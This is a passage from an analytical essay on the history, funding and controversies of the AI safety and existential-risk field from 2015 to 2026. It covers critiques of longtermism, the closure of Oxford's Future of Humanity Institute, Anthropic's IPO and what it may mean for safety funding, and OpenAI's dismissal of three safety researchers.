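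Their main proposal was to separate the scientific study of catastrophes and extinction from arguments about which futures are worth having, and to let the public deliberate on those arguments. This would leave the case for preventing extinction largely intact, because extinction would be terrible under many moral theories, but it would weaken the claim that preventing it outranks nearly everything else.

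### Whether donors made dissent costly

Cremer described the paper's reception in a forum post, also called *Democratising Risk*. The paper had gone through 28 versions and about 20 reviewers, and its two authors had lost friends, collaborators and mentors over it. According to Cremer, senior scholars warned them in private that people who criticised central figures might lose their funding from effective altruist donors such as Open Philanthropy. Some tried to prevent publication for that reason. Cremer did not know whether the fear was justified.

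Funders replied that it was not. MacAskill apologised for what they had gone through and offered to fund detailed criticism of effective altruism and longtermism. A commenter from Open Philanthropy wrote that whoever had issued the warnings did not speak for the foundation. The head of EA Funds, another grantmaker, said it was also interested in funding critiques.

These replies are good evidence that the funders did not intend to punish anyone, but they do not show that scholars felt free to speak. One foundation supplied about three quarters of the movement's money for this work, so researchers could reasonably keep quiet even if they had never seen a critic lose a grant. One commenter under the post also gave critics some reason to worry by arguing that funders had a responsibility to limit the reach of harmful and mistaken arguments, though several others objected strongly.

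Some readers thought Cremer and Kemp tried to cover too much in their paper and often asserted points they should have argued for. For example, the two discussed "differential technological development", which means speeding up protective technologies and slowing dangerous ones, but saw no clear reason to prefer it to simple bans. One reader found this a serious omission. An obvious reason to prefer the approach is that a single group can develop a vaccine or a safety method by itself, whereas a ban fails if one capable country ignores it. But slowing a dangerous technology needs cooperation too, so this reason does not settle the matter.

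Cremer wanted to break up the big funding bodies, protect whistle-blowers and let ordinary members of the movement control how money was distributed. Bankman-Fried's bankruptcy less than a year later made these proposals look more urgent. Cremer and Kemp discussed them in an interview on the podcast Critiques of EA (2023), which also linked to a reply whose title sums up the main objection, "The EA community does not own its donors' money". There is little sign that large donors gave up control of their grants.

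The field's academics were more receptive. *Exploring Futures for the Science of Global Risk* (Beard, Cooke and colleagues, 2023) had 14 authors, including Kemp and one from the Red Cross federation. In September 2024, *Democratising Risk* became a chapter of *An Anthology of Global Risk*, alongside work from the field it criticised.

### The argument about eugenics and transhumanism

Émile Torres, a philosopher, spent ten years in the movement before becoming one of its harshest critics. Torres coined the acronym TESCREAL for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Cosmists hope that people will merge with technology and leave biology behind, and the rationalists are the community around LessWrong. Torres described these movements for general readers in Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*,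 and wrote an academic paper about them with the computer scientist Timnit Gebru.

Gebru and Torres argue that the drive to build AGI has its roots in twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics, and that eugenicists' prejudices are still widespread among the people building it (abstract, *The TESCREAL Bundle*, on the website of DAIR, Gebru's research institute). According to Jaiswal's (2025) summary, also titled *The TESCREAL Bundle*, they distinguish older eugenics, which tried to control who had children, from a newer kind that relies on genetic technology. The personal links they cite are mostly well documented, but their conclusions go much further.

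| Documented link | What Gebru and Torres infer |
|---|---|
| Julian Huxley, an early transhumanist, was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962 | Transhumanism is a form of eugenics |
| Bostrom and Yudkowsky both belonged to the Extropian mailing list in the 1990s | The later movements form a single ideology |
| In 2002 Bostrom listed falling intelligence, caused by differences in birth rates, as an existential risk | Eugenic attitudes are still widespread |
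| Shane Legg and Demis Hassabis had contacts in these circles before DeepMind took its first investment | These beliefs, as well as profit, explain the race to build AGI |

Huxley's career shows where some of the ideas came from, but not what people who work on AI safety want now. Many transhumanists favour letting people choose to enhance themselves, and one can object to that without equating it with compulsory sterilisation. FHI had also stopped researching cognitive enhancement by about 2010. Bostrom's 2002 paper and a racist email he sent to the Extropian list in 1996 are better evidence. But in the paper he thought that genetic change was too slow to matter before other developments overtook it, and one man's writings cannot show that a prejudice is widespread, which would take a survey of the people in question or a study of their decisions.

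The claim about AGI is stronger in a modest form. These circles helped to start DeepMind, one of the leading companies. Legg took up AGI after reading the transhumanist Ray Kurzweil, and Hassabis found the company's main early investor through the Singularity Institute's conference. Torres went further in Hendrix's interview and said that hardly anyone would be discussing AGI today if these ideologies had never existed. That is doubtful, because the mathematician Norbert Wiener was already warning in 1960 that machines might come to dominate people, as Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* recounts, and I. J. Good described the intelligence explosion five years later. OpenAI's founders also wrote much more about Google than about a posthuman future in their private emails of 2015.

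The fullest reply is by the writer Ozy Brennan, who accepts in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle* that the acronym picks out real shared assumptions, such as the belief that AI will largely determine the future. Yudkowsky, who wants to stop AI research indefinitely, and the investor Marc Andreessen, who wants to speed it up, both assume this. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who would seem much alike to a medieval peasant because both believe in elections and free speech, but whose programmes differ. Many effective altruists worry about AI without being transhumanists. Even Globaia, which publishes an outline of the paper, notes that not everyone connected with these movements holds all the views.

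Brennan concludes that the real disagreement is about facts. Someone who thinks AI might kill everyone within 30 years will worry about AI more than about climate change, whatever their philosophy. Brennan's argument is mostly right about whether to worry, since the deaths of everyone now alive would be a disaster on any view, but it is less convincing about how much to sacrifice. If a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction is worth more than saving a billion people today, as Bostrom calculated, then philosophy matters a lot. Brennan answers that hardly anyone acts on such calculations and that large donors still support charities that help people alive now.

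### Whether talk of extinction served AI companies

Gebru and Torres also argue that AI developers use the language of "safety" to escape accountability for the harm their products do. A company might benefit from warning about extinction, because the warning makes its product sound immensely powerful and might lead lawmakers to regulate machines that do not exist yet instead of present ones. Jacob Metcalf, who co-edited the *First Monday* issue, told Hendrix that non-profits linked to effective altruism and longtermism spent $10 million a year on fellowships in Congress. He feared that this crowded out other views.

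Evidence for the charge could include internal messages in which executives emphasised extinction to win customers or weaken regulation. It could also include lawmakers dropping plans to deal with bias or fraud after hearing about superintelligence, or the companies paying the people who gave the warnings.

The messages made public so far suggest that the founders' concern was sincere, at least in 2015. Sam Altman and Elon Musk wrote to each other privately about the danger months before they had a company or a product to sell. Torres also thinks the founders are sincere and that profit is at most half of the explanation for what their companies do. They could still have been cynical later, when OpenAI had customers and lobbyists. The money also went mostly from the community to the companies. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million, and Jaan Tallinn invested in both DeepMind and Anthropic,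 though this gave him a financial interest in AI.

There is little evidence that the warnings led lawmakers to pay less attention to other problems. Ahmed told Hendrix that the community's influence on the media and policy had been "extraordinarily effective", which may be true even if other problems received no less attention. To test this, one would have to compare what legislators did about bias, privacy or fraud before and after the warnings became prominent.

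Many members of the community have also attacked the companies. In 2023 FLI called on all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and Yudkowsky wrote in TIME that governments should be willing to bomb data centres. Holly Elmore, who founded the American branch of the campaign group PauseAI, spoke at a "Stop the AI Race" protest in 2026, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. A company would be unlikely to choose such people to advertise its products. Critics can answer that even a call for a ban makes the technology sound powerful, but then no statement about extinction could count as evidence against the charge that such statements are advertising.

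The community's greatest help to the companies was probably unintentional. Its warnings persuaded ambitious people that AGI was possible and that whoever built it first would matter enormously. Transformer notes that the same writings that alarm today's protesters inspired Altman to found OpenAI. For years the community usually advised developers to do more safety research, not to stop, which was easy to accept because they could hire the researchers and keep building.

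### Relations between AI ethics and AI safety researchers

Researchers in AI ethics mostly study harm that is already happening, such as hiring software that marks down applicants who are not white men, or face recognition that leads the police to arrest the wrong person. Many of the critics above come from this field. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who took leave from his university to work on safety at OpenAI, at first assumed that AI ethics and AI safety were the same thing. *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (Häggström, 2024) reports that by November 2022 Aaronson had learned that the two communities "despise each other". He compared them to the rival People's Fronts in Monty Python's *Life of Brian*.

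More recent work suggests a divide over methods as well as politics. For *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 researchers from both fields, and interviewed 17 of them, about research on human subjects, such as interviews and experiments with people who use AI. Respondents broadly agreed that such research was valuable, but the technical researchers rated it lower than the others did and worked less often with people from other disciplines. Some interviewees with technical backgrounds criticised their colleagues for reducing a complicated harm to a single score.

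Bo and colleagues found most of their survey respondents through a conference that brings the two camps together, so researchers who want nothing to do with the other camp are probably missing. They also sorted respondents by discipline, not by camp, which makes the survey a poor measure of hostility between the camps. They list four ways, drawn from earlier work, in which the camps deal with each other: open confrontation, ignoring each other, working side by side on separate problems, and trying to build links. They also report that AI safety has broadened in response to its critics and now includes more work on governance and on how AI systems fit into organisations.

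Part of the dispute is about which research counts as AI safety. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that the term should cover any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, though they acknowledge that this conflicts with how many researchers and organisations in the field use it. Their definition would include research on biased hiring software as well as research on machines that resist being switched off. It would also make the field in 2015 much larger than Seb Farquhar's estimate of $3.28 million, which covered only work explicitly aimed at existential risk.

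## Closures, new institutes and new money, 2023 to 2026

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) closed on 16 April 2024, after 19 years at Oxford. By then, companies, independent evaluators and governments had taken over much of the work it started. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had switched from research to campaigning against the technology it once hoped to build. In November 2026 Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time, and its founders, staff and early backers now hold far more money than the field has ever had.

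### The last years of FHI

FHI hired most researchers for two or three years and offered only about 30 per cent of them an extension, according to Sandberg. It therefore needed a steady supply of new people, which the Faculty of Philosophy cut off in 2020 by freezing hiring and fundraising. Ough reports in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* that the faculty sometimes agreed to exceptions, but that by June 2022 FHI had no more staff than in 2017.

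FHI lost projects as well as people to bureaucracy. Early in the pandemic, its researchers set up a COVID-19 forecasting service that reached 10,000 users a day. A donor offered money to extend the forecasts to the whole world, but the grant would have paid for outside software engineers. The university could not easily accept it on those terms, and the extension never happened.

In January 2023 Nick Bostrom learned that somebody was searching the archives of the Extropian mailing list for embarrassing messages, so he decided to publish the worst of his own first. In a 1996 email, written when he was 23, he had said that black people were less intelligent than white people and had used a racial slur to describe how others would take such a remark. In *Apology for an Old Email*, Bostrom called the message disgusting and said he had apologised within 24 hours of sending it. He now blamed unequal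 access to education, nutrition and health care for some differences in cognitive ability. He left it to experts to debate whether genes also contributed to differences between groups.

Many readers thought the apology made things worse, mainly because of that last point. *Nick Bostrom should step down as Director of FHI*, an anonymous post from March 2023, collected the reactions. The acting director of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge had wanted a clear rejection of "race science". Jonas Sandbrink, FHI's last full-time biosecurity researcher, had resigned over Bostrom's behaviour.

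Oxford suspended Bostrom while it investigated and forbade him to contact his colleagues. In August 2023 it told him that it did not consider him a racist and believed his apology was sincere. FHI had no working director for those seven months, and Ough was told that the university refused to discuss the institute's future with anyone but Bostrom. Senior staff had considered appointing a chief executive, joining one of Oxford's colleges, moving to the physics faculty or leaving the university, but none of these plans succeeded.

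In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts. In March 2024 a university IT worker told Lewis Hammond, an AI researcher at FHI, that the institute was closing and that he would have to return his computer.

### Competing explanations for the closure

In FHI's final report, Sandberg blames "gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy". Every former staff member Ough interviewed believed the university had designed the freeze and other measures to hold FHI back. Bostrom thought the faculty was used to replacing a specialist in ancient philosophy every forty years, while FHI wanted to change its research quickly and hire people to match.

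Some of FHI's own people put more of the blame on FHI. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who worked there from 2011 to 2015, wrote that it "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". Most offences were small. Staff used Gmail instead of the university's email and travelled without filling in risk assessments. Once they bought a SIM card for a visitor and forgot to cancel it, and the faculty had to pay the bills. In a comment on Sandberg's report, Ó hÉigeartaigh guessed that Bostrom's poor handling of the faculty was the largest single cause of the closure. But he also thought that only Bostrom could have created FHI, and that it took Bostrom's stubbornness to resist the pressure to do more ordinary academic work. Ó hÉigeartaigh had left five years before the freeze, so he did not see the worst of the dispute.

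Owen Cotton-Barratt, who ran FHI's programme for young researchers, saw more of the dispute. He resigned in August 2021, and in his letter he praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but called him a bad delegator who communicated too little with staff and put his own research ahead of FHI's relations with the university. The letter reached the faculty, though not through Cotton-Barratt. Bostrom thought it was well meant but said it "set us back administratively by about a year". According to the anonymous post, Bostrom's micromanagement had driven away five to ten administrators in a decade.

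The university has said little about the closure. Cherwell's *Institute accused of ‘eugenics on steroids’ shut down by Oxford University* quotes a spokesperson who called the decision difficult and thanked the researchers. Oxford told Ough that it regularly considers the best structures for its research. Neither statement explains the freeze, and the chair of the faculty declined to be interviewed. Bostrom says the university told him that it lacked the capacity to manage FHI and that the email had nothing to do with its decision.

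The dates support the second of those claims, since the freeze began more than two years before Bostrom published the email. Someone whom reviewers had consulted about FHI's place in Oxford recalled, in a comment under *FHI has shut down yesterday*, that relations were "already highly dysfunctional" before the controversy. The email may still have mattered, because FHI needed allies to help it find another home and the scandal made them harder to win.

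Bureaucracy cannot be the whole explanation either. The Global Priorities Institute, which also worked on the long-run future, belonged to the same faculty and was still running when FHI closed. Its more conventional work probably helped. Niel Bowerman, a former assistant director of FHI, said the faculty valued papers in prestigious journals, while FHI valued ideas that could improve the world. FHI also made things worse by asking Open Philanthropy, its largest donor, to press the vice-chancellor for more autonomy. Sandberg concedes that FHI "did not invest enough in university politics". A more tactful director might have avoided the freeze, but once it was in place FHI had little chance of recovering.

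### The other institutes of 2015

In January 2024 MIRI changed its purpose for the second time. It no longer expected its research on making AI safe to succeed in time, and announced that it would prioritize persuading governments and the public to halt the development of machines more intelligent than people. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argued for a halt in their 2025 book for general readers, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In December 2025 MIRI began its first fundraiser in six years, seeking $6 million, compared with the $1.65 million it spent in 2015.

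The Future of Life Institute (FLI) also became a campaigning organisation. In October 2025 it published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely, and strong public support. This went further than its earlier call for a six-month pause. More than 100,000 people signed the statement, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. FLI can campaign against the whole industry because its funding still comes mainly from Vitalik Buterin's gift.

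The institutes with a broader scope changed less. CSER stayed in Cambridge, and in 2023 the historian Matthew Connelly became its director. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute remains a small think tank led by Seth Baum.

Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving in November 2025, as it began to do more work for donors other than Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. It has directed more than $8 billion to all its causes since 2014, according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026). It had been dominant in existential risk for most of the previous decade, but its chief executive, Alexander Berger, said in July 2026 that he did not expect it to play "an overwhelmingly dominant role", though it might grow a lot.

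### What took over FHI's work

No single body replaced FHI. Its governance programme had left Oxford in 2021 to become the Centre for the Governance of AI. FHI's technical researchers went to companies and start-ups. Toby Ord moved to the Oxford Martin School, where he works on AI governance, and Sandberg joined the new Mimir Center for Long Term Futures Research. Bostrom is now principal researcher at the Macrostrategy Research Initiative, a company registered in August 2023, while he was still FHI's director. Cotton-Barratt writes for Forethought, a research organisation, and several of his 2026 articles are about how AI could help people reason and coordinate better.

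The largest new kind of work is testing AI models. In 2015 there was little to test, because the systems that worried FHI did not exist. METR, which began as a team at a non-profit founded by Paul Christiano, measures what the most advanced models can do without human help. Apollo Research in London looks for signs that a model is deceiving the people who use or train it. Both became separate organisations in 2023. Neither is owned by a developer, but both need the developers' permission to study a model before its release or to see internal data.

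Governments set up their own institutes at about the same time. Britain opened its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and later renamed it the AI Security Institute. It grew out of a taskforce that had received £100 million from the government, about seven and a half times the largest grant FHI ever received. The United States created a similar body, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Some of their first leaders came from the small field of 2015 and its offshoots. Jade Leung, who was in FHI's governance programme when it began in 2017, became chief technology officer of the British institute, and Christiano became head of AI safety at the American one.

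FHI's most distinctive work, and the hardest to replace, came from giving people several years to think about questions that no funder or faculty had asked. A government institute answers to ministers and an evaluator must keep up with the next model, so neither has much time for such questions. At a gathering in an Oxford pub after the closure, Ord said that perhaps nothing would replace FHI, and that perhaps this was all right. Sandberg saw an advantage in having many organisations, because FHI's members had come to share a picture of the future that probably needed "more constant challenge".

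### How much the field has grown

Stephen McAleese estimated in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* that the equivalent of about 1,100 people worked full time on AI safety in September 2025, about 600 of them on technical work and 500 on governance, advocacy and other non-technical work.

There is no matching headcount for 2015, but Seb Farquhar's estimate that the field spent $3.28 million that year allows a rough calculation. That would have paid for 11 people at the $300,000 a year he assumed for a researcher at an AI developer, or 22 at $150,000, which is closer to what the institutes paid. By these estimates, the field grew 50 to 100 times larger in ten years, to 1,100 people. At the same rates, employing that many would cost between $165 million and $330 million a year.

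This probably overstates the growth. Farquhar counted only work explicitly aimed at existential risk. Many of the people in the 2025 count work for companies, where one team may work both on preventing a catastrophe and on stopping a chatbot from giving bad medical advice. If only half of the 1,100 meet Farquhar's definition, the field has grown between 25 and 50 times. Higher salaries since 2015 would raise the cost in dollars but not the number of people.

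The AI industry has grown at least as fast. Google bought DeepMind in 2014 for roughly 180 times what the field spent the following year. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it went public, between 250 and 500 times the field's estimated annual cost. Comparing a company sale with a share offering is only approximate, but it provides no evidence that AI safety has become less neglected relative to AI.

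### Anthropic's flotation

Anthropic priced its shares at $83 on 18 November 2026, and trading began the next day. *Here's who's getting the richest from Anthropic's $81 billion IPO* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) lists the main winners as the seven founders, early employees, and investors such as Amazon and Google. Some of the early investors had been funding work on AI risk for years.

According to Forbes.kz's *Как Anthropic сделала одного из своих первых инвесторов миллиардером* (2026), Dario Amodei approached Jaan Tallinn in early 2021, when Anthropic was looking for its first investors, and Tallinn's shares have since made him a billionaire. Moskovitz and Tuna also invested early, and Moskovitz attended board meetings as a non-voting observer. In early 2025 the couple moved their stake, now worth billions of dollars, into a non-profit so that they would not profit from it personally. Their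 spokesman would not name the non-profit to *The New York Times*, whose report is reproduced in Matrice Jacobine's *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (2026).

The company, its staff and its founders have promised much larger sums.

| Promise | Value at $83 a share | Value at $120 a share |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | $70bn | $102bn |
| Shares pledged by staff | $20bn | $29bn |
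| Anthropic's matching of staff pledges | $46bn | $67bn |
| Founders' pledge of 80% of their shares | $112bn | $162bn |
| Total | $248bn | $360bn |

The first column of values uses the offer price. The second is close to the price on 4 December, when *Fortune* put the shares about 45 per cent above the offer price. The staff and matching figures come from a TechCrunch estimate, which Canelakes (2026) explains in *'Voluntary, revocable'*. About half of Anthropic's employees take part. For each share they pledge, the company adds three for long-serving employees and one for newer ones. The Public Benefit Fund may also receive another 2 per cent of the company each time Anthropic's value rises by half. The first such increase would come at about $124.50 a share.

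Little of this money is available yet. Most staff cannot sell or give away the bulk of their shares until spring 2027, and the founders may have to wait until November for most of theirs. The Public Benefit Fund has no timetable for giving. The founders' pledge is the least certain, because Anthropic describes it in its filing as voluntary and revocable. The founders would lose hardly any power by fulfilling it. Together they hold 50.1 per cent of the votes on most shareholder matters, and Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, calculates that each could give away 98 per cent of their shares and keep a say in how the group votes. A separate trust can appoint most of the board.

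Nobody knows how much of the money will go to AI safety. Anthropic says the Public Benefit Fund may support charities or pay groups of people directly, such as workers affected by AI. It has also promised $200 million for work on AI and jobs, $150 million for a scheme that places young people in non-profits, and $50 million for charities around San Francisco. Canelakes mentions only one gift specifically for AI safeguards, $40 million to a campaign group called Public First Action. Many of Anthropic's staff are interested in global poverty or animal welfare.

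But even one per cent of $360 billion would be $3.6 billion, enough to fund AI safety at its 2025 size for 11 to 22 years. Spending it well would be difficult. Kumar Garg, who matches donors with scientific projects, told Pollard that "deploying philanthropic capital is hard", and FHI left a large part of its biggest grant unspent.

### Safety work paid for with AI shares

A safety organisation that depends on Anthropic shares has a financial interest in Anthropic's success, and this matters even if nobody threatens the organisation. If it campaigns for a halt to AI training, it is supporting a policy that would probably shrink its own budget. Finding a serious fault in one of Anthropic's models may hurt the company that employs its donors.

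Holding shares in Anthropic has not stopped its two best-known early backers from calling for a slowdown. Moskovitz said in November that AI was "moving too fast" and that Anthropic should slow down with everyone else. Tallinn went further in a BBC interview in December, calling for a moratorium on training new models because they might begin to improve themselves without human help. Daily Baltic's *Jaan Tallinn warns AI could threaten humanity with extinction* (2026) reports that his proposal would let people keep using existing models in the meantime. Dina's *Anthropic backer Tallinn on AI training* (2026) quotes him as saying of AI training, "That process needs to stop."

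However, both men were already rich from Skype or Facebook, and neither works for Anthropic. An employee whose savings are almost entirely in the company's shares would lose much more from a moratorium, and may also believe that Anthropic makes AI safer. Such a donor could in good faith prefer research that helps the company over campaigns to stop it.

One argument for holding the shares is that if AI advances quickly, the danger and Anthropic's value probably both grow, so the money would be largest when the field needed it most. But the share price also depends on competition, interest rates and the mood of investors. It moved by more than $30 in the first three days of trading. The field had a similar problem in 2022, when nearly all its new donors depended on cryptocurrency.

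Donors could reduce both problems by selling their shares as soon as the rules allow and giving the money to funds whose managers have no stake in any AI company. Disclosing where the money is held would also help. Until Moskovitz and Tuna name their non-profit, outsiders cannot tell which safety groups, if any, rely on its Anthropic shares.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Most arguments for joining an AI developer assume that safety researchers can disagree with their employer. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on sensitive information. According to the Associated Press, it also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

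The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, the outside evaluator, and that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three wrote that they feared OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had discouraged other staff from disagreeing openly about safety.

Both accounts could be partly true. A company with valuable secrets needs rules about what its staff may tell outsiders, and a researcher can break those rules while trying to make a product safer. But an evaluator like METR depends on the company's researchers for information, much of which is sensitive. OpenAI wrote the rules, investigated the three and decided their punishment. To judge whether it acted fairly, one would need to see the messages to METR, the policy in force at the time, and how OpenAI had treated other employees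 who shared similar information.

Whoever is right, other OpenAI researchers now have reason to be more careful about what they tell an evaluator. FHI's researchers also had trouble with their employer, but no AI developer could fire them.
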